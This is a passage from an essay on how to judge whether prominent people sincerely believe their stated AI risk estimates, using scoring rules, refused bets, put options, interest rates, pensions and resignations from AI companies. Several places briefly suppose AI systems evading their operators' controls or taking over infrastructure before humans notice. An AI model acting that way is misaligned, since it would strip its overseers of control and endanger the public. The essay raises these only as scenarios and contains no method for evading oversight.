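The truth serum has a different problem when speakers have already made their positions public. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, so it works only if people are unsure how common each answer will be. Suppose a panel of well-known authors and executives is asked whether the risk is above 10%, and everyone can tell from their books and interviews that 30% of them will say "yes". The actual and predicted shares are both 30%, so "yes" scores ln 1, or zero, and so does "no". A panellist who secretly disagrees with her own book can therefore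 repeat its position without losing points.

Peer scores also do nothing to offset outside rewards. The author who gains $1,000 a point would exaggerate by as much as she did under the ordinary quadratic rule, but she would start from what she expects the reference forecaster to say instead of from her own belief. Even an observer who knew exactly what she gained could work out only that expectation.

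### Panels without a stake

The methods are better suited to a sponsor who wants a good estimate and doesn't care who believes what. Suppose an official asks 50 engineers how likely an AI system is to evade its operators' controls. Each engineer has tested a different part of the system, none has taken a public position, and they broadly agree on how to interpret the tests. An engineer who found a serious fault would expect her colleagues to have found faults too, so she could report her concern without expecting to be paid less for it. Even here, the official should compare the results with those from engineers paid a flat fee, because the experiments don't yet show that peer scoring would do better.

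In *Save 2050*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a worldwide forecasting system that would use peer prediction as an "artificial anchor" for claims about 2050, whose outcomes won't be known for decades. They would label these scores as provisional and keep them separate from scores based on facts. This is a sensible precaution, since a forecaster could earn high scores for years by anticipating a consensus that turns out to be wrong.

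If a named speaker took part in any of these schemes, her answer would be hard to compare with what she says in public. Someone who writes in her book that the risk is 20%, and then says 1% under reciprocal scoring, may still sincerely believe the 20% figure, because the sponsor paid her to predict what the other panel would say.

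## What refused bets, investments and careers reveal

Most prominent speakers on AI have never joined a forecasting panel or made scored predictions. The public can still see which bets they refuse, and sometimes how they invest and whether they stay in their jobs. A refused bet is evidence of insincerity only to the extent that insincere speakers are more likely to refuse than sincere ones, though critics often treat it as a confession.

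Suppose 90% of sincere speakers and 98% of insincere ones would refuse a particular bet. By Bayes' rule, a refusal multiplies the odds of insincerity by 0.98/0.90, or 1.09, so an observer who started at even odds would become 52% confident that the speaker was insincere. She would learn much more from an acceptance, because sincere speakers accept this bet five times as often as insincere ones (10% versus 2%). She would then be 83% confident that the speaker was sincere.

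Ten refusals would multiply the odds by about 2.3 if each had an independent cause. But a speaker who dislikes gambling will refuse all ten bets for the same reason, so the last nine refusals add almost no evidence.

Sincere people can have many reasons to refuse a bet. It may not test what the speaker claimed, or it may end in 2028 although he expects trouble in the 2030s. Someone who gives a disaster a 20% chance should turn down an even-odds bet that it will happen. A bet also takes time to negotiate, ties up money and can attract ridicule. Many courts won't enforce wagers, and American law forbids directors and senior officers of a listed company to sell its shares short. Some people think gambling is wrong, like those who declined to take part in the study of Camping's followers.

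A challenger can make refusals more informative by removing some of these reasons to refuse. He could let the speaker choose the date and the odds, appoint a neutral judge and send the winnings to charity. If only 30% of sincere speakers would refuse an offer like that, a refusal would raise our observer's estimate that the speaker is insincere from 50% to 77%.

The same rule applies to sceptics. In 2026 Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI will cause doom, to a public debate with $5,000 staked against $1,000. According to Shapira, Pinker declined the debate as a "spectator sport". A sincere sceptic could easily decline for that reason, and a debate tests debating skill more than belief, so his refusal is very weak evidence of what he believes.

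### Ten million dollars for Elon Musk

In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry's forecasts, offered to bet against this. The investor Damion Hankejh raised the stake to $10 million, and Marcus published the challenge as an open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk doesn't appear to have replied in public.

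Ten million dollars mattered about as much to Musk, who was then worth roughly $190 billion, as $10 does to someone with $200,000. If he believed his forecast at 60%, he could expect to gain only $2 million at even odds. He also had a new AI company, xAI, which announced a month later that it had raised $6 billion. Musk would have ignored the letter if he was insincere, to avoid an embarrassing loss, but he might also have ignored it if he was sincere, because he receives a great many challenges. Even accepting the bet would have been weak evidence of sincerity, since he could have treated the stake as advertising.

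Marcus's letter also did not define "smarter than any one human." At the end of 2025, the best AI systems could outdo nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but still failed at tasks that most office workers find easy. Marcus would probably have won the bet, but the two sides could have argued about the result for months.

People who offer a bet don't always put much of their own money at risk, either. If Marcus and Hankejh thought there was a 1% chance that Musk would accept and a 5% chance that they would then lose, they were risking $5,000 on average. One reader of the letter offered to add $50 million of venture capitalists' money.

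Marcus later found an opponent willing to settle terms: Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected AI to progress quickly. They announced a bet at 10:1 odds, with criteria taken from two of Marcus's earlier essays. That bet is better evidence that both men meant what they said, because each could object to the criteria before he signed.

### Seventeen conditions for a normal economy

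The writer Freddie deBoer made a much more specific offer in February 2026. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, he proposed to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the American economy by 14 February 2029. He complained that commentators kept accepting wild predictions without evidence.

Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists deBoer's 17 conditions, all of which must hold for him to win. Unemployment must be no higher than 18%. Inflation-adjusted output must be no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level, and the S&P 500 must be no more than 60% below or 225% above its level that month. No official occupational category may lose half its jobs. Other conditions cover productivity, profits, wages and inequality.

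These limits are so wide that deBoer could still win the bet if unemployment reached 17%, output fell by a quarter and share prices fell by half. In a comment under a post by the economist Arnold Kling, someone who is evidently deBoer explains that he had trouble finding limits that a disaster unrelated to AI wouldn't breach. The pandemic, for example, pushed American unemployment to nearly 15% in 2020.

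On the other hand, he loses if a single condition fails. If each had an independent 97% chance of holding, the chance that all 17 would hold is only 60%. The price on Manifold soon after the offer was also 60%, as was Kling's estimate in *AI and the Economy*. Kling and several Manifold users thought the condition on occupations was the weak point, because "category" could mean a small trade. One user mentioned interpreters and translators. If half of them lost their jobs, Alexander would win $5,000 even if the economy were otherwise ordinary.

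The only account of Alexander's reply is second-hand. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer, reports that Alexander balked at three years and proposed ten. DeBoer called this a "motte-and-bailey", which means making an extravagant claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The two had not agreed terms as of 18 February, and there is no public sign that they have since.

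The charge is unfair because Alexander had not predicted an economic upheaval by early 2029. In *My AI Opinions*, published that June, he gives a 25% chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and 50% by 2034. Companies would then need time to adopt it. Someone with those views should refuse an even bet over three years but might well accept one over ten. Kling, who had no stake in the argument, took much the same view. He favoured deBoer over three years but thought that many or all of the limits would be breached within six or eight.

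Alexander wrote down those dates four months after the offer, so he could have chosen them to suit his reply. An insincere speaker would also prefer ten years to three, because a distant loss hurts less. We would therefore expect the same counteroffer from a sincere speaker or an insincere one.

DeBoer's real target may have been Amodei. The summary quotes Amodei as predicting the loss of half of all jobs within a couple of years, but he told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of *entry-level white-collar* jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. DeBoer could win his unemployment condition across most of that 10–20% range.

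People who expect fast AI progress do accept bets when the odds fit their beliefs. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet that five people agreed to in August on the social network X. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per person will grow by at least 15% within one year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against them. At these 4:1 odds, MacAskill's side only needs to believe the chance is above 20%, whereas deBoer's even odds required a belief above 50%.

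### Tyler Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen asks worried speakers to bet against the stock market, where they don't have to find someone to take the other side. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that are well "out of the money" and keeping the rest of one's savings in shares. A *put* is the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date, and it is out of the money if that price is below the current share price. Such puts are cheap and pay only in a crash. If the crash never comes, the buyer can regard the cost as a mistaken insurance policy.

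Cowen is answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Chivers thinks betting against shares would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen replies that most bad scenarios include a period of alarm in which someone holding puts could sell them before anyone dies. People who own AI shares don't impress him, because ordinary shares earn a normal return even if the owner's theory is wrong. "It is your shorts, whether explicit or implicit, that reveal your true soul," he writes. He suspects that worried people don't buy puts because, deep down, they think things won't be that bad.

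Whether a sincere person would buy a put depends on how she expects an AI disaster to unfold as well as on how likely she thinks it is. Suppose the share index stands at 100, and a one-year put that lets its owner sell at 60 costs 50 cents. In an AI crash the index would fall to 30, so the put would pay $30. If money were three times as useful to her after the crash, she should buy if she thought the chance of a crash was above about 0.55% a year. Now suppose she gives extinction by AI a 10% chance over the next ten years, or about 1% a year. If she expects every catastrophe to begin with a crash, she should buy. If she expects only one in three to begin that way, the annual chance of a crash is about 0.35%, and she should keep her money.

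Cowen addresses this objection in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026). One critic had said that AIs would already control all the infrastructure by the time any humans began to worry about a takeover. Cowen points out that the critic is a human who is already worried. He asks why the evidence would never persuade investors if it is going to accumulate, and how the critic can be so sure if it isn't. These are good questions about whether the belief is reasonable, but a person can sincerely hold an unreasonable belief, and Cowen himself allows that this one isn't strictly self-contradictory.

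Cowen also quickly dismisses objections that the podcast host Rob Wiblin had collected. If you can't tell which shares to bet against, he says, the risk can't be very systemic. If you don't know when the trouble will start, you can keep buying puts. And someone who pays for puts out of savings and then dies suddenly has given up no consumption. These replies are correct, but the buyer would still have paid for the puts in every future where she survives. Ten years of puts at Cowen's rates would cost her $50,000 to $100,000.

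Matthew Yglesias thinks Cowen has misunderstood what worried people expect. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, published in September 2026, he says the investment advice he gets from them is mostly bullish. They told him to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia, which he did profitably, and to take a job at Anthropic for the stock, which he didn't. Some recommend out-of-the-money calls, which pay if the market rises sharply. They think AI will become enormously powerful and may then kill everyone, and the first prediction matters far more to an investor. For an investor, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble.

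Yglesias predicts that Cowen won't be satisfied with this answer, and he finds it "a little embarrassing" that the worried view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism. If he is right, a person's shares may show whether she thinks AI will be powerful, but not whether she fears it. An enthusiast who sees no danger and a researcher who gives extinction a 30% chance might own the same shares.

Cowen's test works better on people who call AI a bubble, since they should expect AI shares to fall. Burry, who alleges that the warnings are meant to win regulation, passed it in November 2025, when he disclosed that his fund held put options on Nvidia and the software company Palantir. Buying them is decent evidence that he thought the shares were overpriced, but it also gave him a financial reason to persuade others that they were.

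### What interest rates add

Hope and fear about AI can cancel out in a share price. If profits grow steadily, and an investor sees a constant danger of extinction, the most she should pay for each dollar of annual profit is

1 / (required return − growth + annual chance of extinction).

An investor who wants a 7% annual return, expects profits to grow 2% a year and sees no danger of extinction will pay 1/0.05, or $20, for each dollar of annual profit. An investor who also wants 7% but expects 6% growth and a 4% annual chance of extinction will pay the same, even though she thinks humanity has a one-in-three chance of dying out within ten years. Shapira did a similar calculation and got a price of 20 times profits, about what investors were paying for the S&P 500. He concedes more to Cowen on interest rates.

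Hope and fear push interest rates in the same direction. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. If savers become scarce, borrowers have to offer more. In a standard model, the real interest rate is

impatience + *θ* × growth + annual chance of extinction,

where *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1%, *θ* at 1 and growth at 1.5%, the rate is 2.5%. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years would raise it to about 3.6%. An AI boom with 10% annual growth and no danger would raise it to 11%.

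The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in early 2023. They showed that countries where people expect faster growth tend to have higher real interest rates, and observed that long-term real rates were far from the levels that either a boom or a likely extinction would imply. They concluded that investors expected neither within the next few decades. They pointed out that anyone who disagreed could borrow cheaply or bet against long-term bonds.

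In a 2025 paper, "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?", Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors expect a boom or a catastrophe sooner, long-term yields should have risen. Instead, they typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under the paper's economic model, investors had either lowered their growth forecasts or come to think that extinction and extreme abundance were less likely, but the yields can't show which. Markets also react only to surprises, so a release that fell short of expectations could lower yields even if investors still took AI very seriously.

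We can't learn much about a named speaker from either study. Pension funds, banks and governments hold most bonds, and a worried author could bet everything she owns against bonds without moving the yield. She may disagree with the market. If she doesn't bet against it, we still have to interpret her refusal.

### Pensions and loans

The psychologist Paul Bloom heard a computer science professor tell a festival audience that there was a 99% chance of AI wiping out humanity in about ten years. Bloom later asked him whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education. The professor avoided the question, and Bloom guessed that the professor's views didn't affect how he lived. After Hubinger's statement, a columnist in The Irish Times asked readers why anyone should invest in a pension if there is a more than 10% chance that everyone will soon be dead.

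The two cases are very different. Suppose a woman earns $100,000 a year and would save $10,000 of it for retirement if she saw no danger. Her savings will be all she has to live on in retirement, and the value of money to her rises with its logarithm. The table shows how much she should save if she thinks humanity may die out before she retires.

| Her credence in extinction before retirement | Best yearly saving |
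|---|---|
| 0% | $10,000 |
| 10% | $9,090 |
| 50% | $5,260 |
| 95% | $550 |
| 99% | $110 |

Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% should cut her pension contributions by about a tenth, which nobody would notice. At 99%, she should stop almost entirely, so Bloom's question to the professor was a good one.

A common reply is that even someone who expects doom should plan for survival, since her plans matter only if she survives. This is a good defence for someone who puts the chance of doom at 10%, but a poor one for someone at 95%, because she would be giving up money she could spend now for a future she thinks is unlikely.

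Her savings could also change for reasons unrelated to extinction. She might save more if she expects AI to take her job, or less if she expects it to make everyone rich. In August 2025 The Atlantic reported that Soares puts nothing into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave the magazine a more mixed reason. He said that by the time he could draw on retirement savings, everything would be fully automated, "if we're around".

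Caplan's complaint that no worried person claims to be borrowing heavily has the same limits. If someone would normally refuse to borrow above 5% a year, a 10% chance of extinction over ten years should raise her limit only to about 6%, and most unsecured loans cost more than that. An even chance of extinction within four years should raise it to about 22%, which would make a loan at 12% well worth taking. Heavy borrowing is therefore a fair test of people who think extinction is both likely and near. Yudkowsky and Colbourn have at least borrowed from Caplan.

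Some worried people say they live conventionally because odd behaviour would damage their credibility. A minister probably wouldn't agree to a second meeting with an advocate who said he had cashed in his pension to travel while he still could. That concern could explain why the advocate doesn't sell his house and move to a bunker, but not why he keeps making ordinary pension contributions, which he could stop without anyone knowing. Habit may be a better explanation. Even people with a fatal illness seem to change their finances surprisingly little, apart from medical spending, and this isn't taken as evidence that they don't believe the diagnosis.

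### Acts that cost more to fake

A *costly signal* is an act that requires a smaller sacrifice from a sincere person than from an insincere one. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in "Job Market Signaling" (1973) to explain why employers might pay graduates more even if their courses taught them nothing useful. Suppose a degree raises lifetime pay by $100,000 and costs able students $60,000 in fees and effort, but costs less able students $140,000 because they find studying harder. Only the able students will take the degree, so employers can use it to identify them. If the degree raised pay by $200,000, both groups would take it and employers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

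Giving up money can distinguish sincere speakers from pretenders only if it costs the two groups different amounts. Suppose an AI researcher would give up shares worth $1 million if she resigned in protest. She would expect to lose the full $1 million if she were pretending and saw no danger, but $900,000 on average if she believed there was a 10% chance of extinction before she could spend the money. If resigning brought her attention and new opportunities worth $950,000, she would leave if she were sincere and stay if she were pretending. If they were worth $800,000 she would stay in either case, and if they were worth $1.1 million she would leave in either case.

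Conscience can widen this gap a lot. If the sincere researcher would pay $400,000 to stop doing work that she thinks might kill people, leaving costs her only $500,000, and she will leave for any reward above that. So a resignation may show that someone strongly objects to the work on moral grounds but reveal little about how likely she thinks the harm is.

### Leaving

Kokotajlo took an unusually clear financial risk when he left OpenAI in April 2024. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and its exit terms allowed it to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, and told The New York Times that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and that he had been prepared to lose them all. After Vox reported the terms in May, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares, so he kept his.

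The reversal doesn't weaken the evidence much, because Kokotajlo had refused before he could count on it. Someone pretending to be worried would have needed to expect more than $1.7 million in other rewards. Kokotajlo did become well known, and he now leads the non-profit that published *AI 2027*, but few people outside the field had heard of him in April 2024. We can be fairly confident that he thought the freedom to criticise OpenAI was worth more than most of what he owned. He has put the chance that AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity at 70%. His refusal is consistent with that figure, but it would also be consistent with 20% if he thought the company was being reckless.

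NDTV reported in September 2026 that Coxon had resigned from Anthropic before his equity vested, meaning before the shares became his. Kokotajlo risked shares that he had already earned, but unvested shares are pay for future work, and anyone who changes jobs loses them. Coxon's sacrifice was therefore the difference between what he would have earned by staying and what he can earn elsewhere, and outsiders know neither amount.

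Still, Coxon's resignation is hard to explain as marketing for Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that he accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and he no longer stands to gain if the publicity raises the price of those shares. He might have wanted an audience for himself, and the one he got was a considerable reward, but judging by earlier resignations, he could only have expected a far smaller one. His conduct supports his claim to be sincere about the danger, which he had not quantified.

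Other researchers gave up less when they left their jobs. Lichtenberg also mentions Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Hinton was 75 and had a distinguished career behind him. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in the same month as Leike after disputes over safety and founded a company that investors valued at $32 billion a year later. All three men may have been sincere, but a researcher with no fear of AI might have made Leike's or Sutskever's move for the money.

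### Staying

Critics ask why anyone who thinks AI may kill everyone would keep building it. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic after putting the risk above 10%. His colleagues Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also safety researchers, backed Coxon's account and stayed too.

A sincere person could have a strong reason to stay at an AI company. If Hubinger thought his work lowered the chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point, that would amount to 80,000 expected lives saved, whether he put the overall chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. But a person who privately saw no danger would also stay, for the salary and shares. Since nearly everyone stays, we can infer almost nothing about any one employee's beliefs from their decision to stay.

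Statements by current employees can be more informative. Talk of dangerously powerful AI may not harm Anthropic, for the reasons Seymour gives. But Hubinger also said that the company has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. That is harder to explain as salesmanship, because it is an awkward thing to publish about an employer that wants to sell shares to the public.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. A junior researcher took little risk by signing alongside her bosses. The bosses had more to lose if the government slowed their companies, though they would lose less if it slowed their competitors equally.

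Executives who want looser rules sometimes spend large sums too. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI laws. Shapira discusses a New York Times report that Brockman has since backed out of giving another $25 million. For someone with a large stake in OpenAI, the first donation could have been a good investment whether he thought the danger was 0% or 10%. Backing out may show only that the donations had become unpopular.

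An executive who says the danger is practically zero could make a more convincing promise. Suppose he owns $100 million of property unrelated to AI and legally binds himself to give it all up if one of his company's systems kills a thousand people. He would expect to lose almost nothing if he believes what he says, but $5 million on average if he privately gives such a disaster a 5% chance. His lawyers would surely advise against the promise whatever he believed, so we shouldn't conclude much if he declined.
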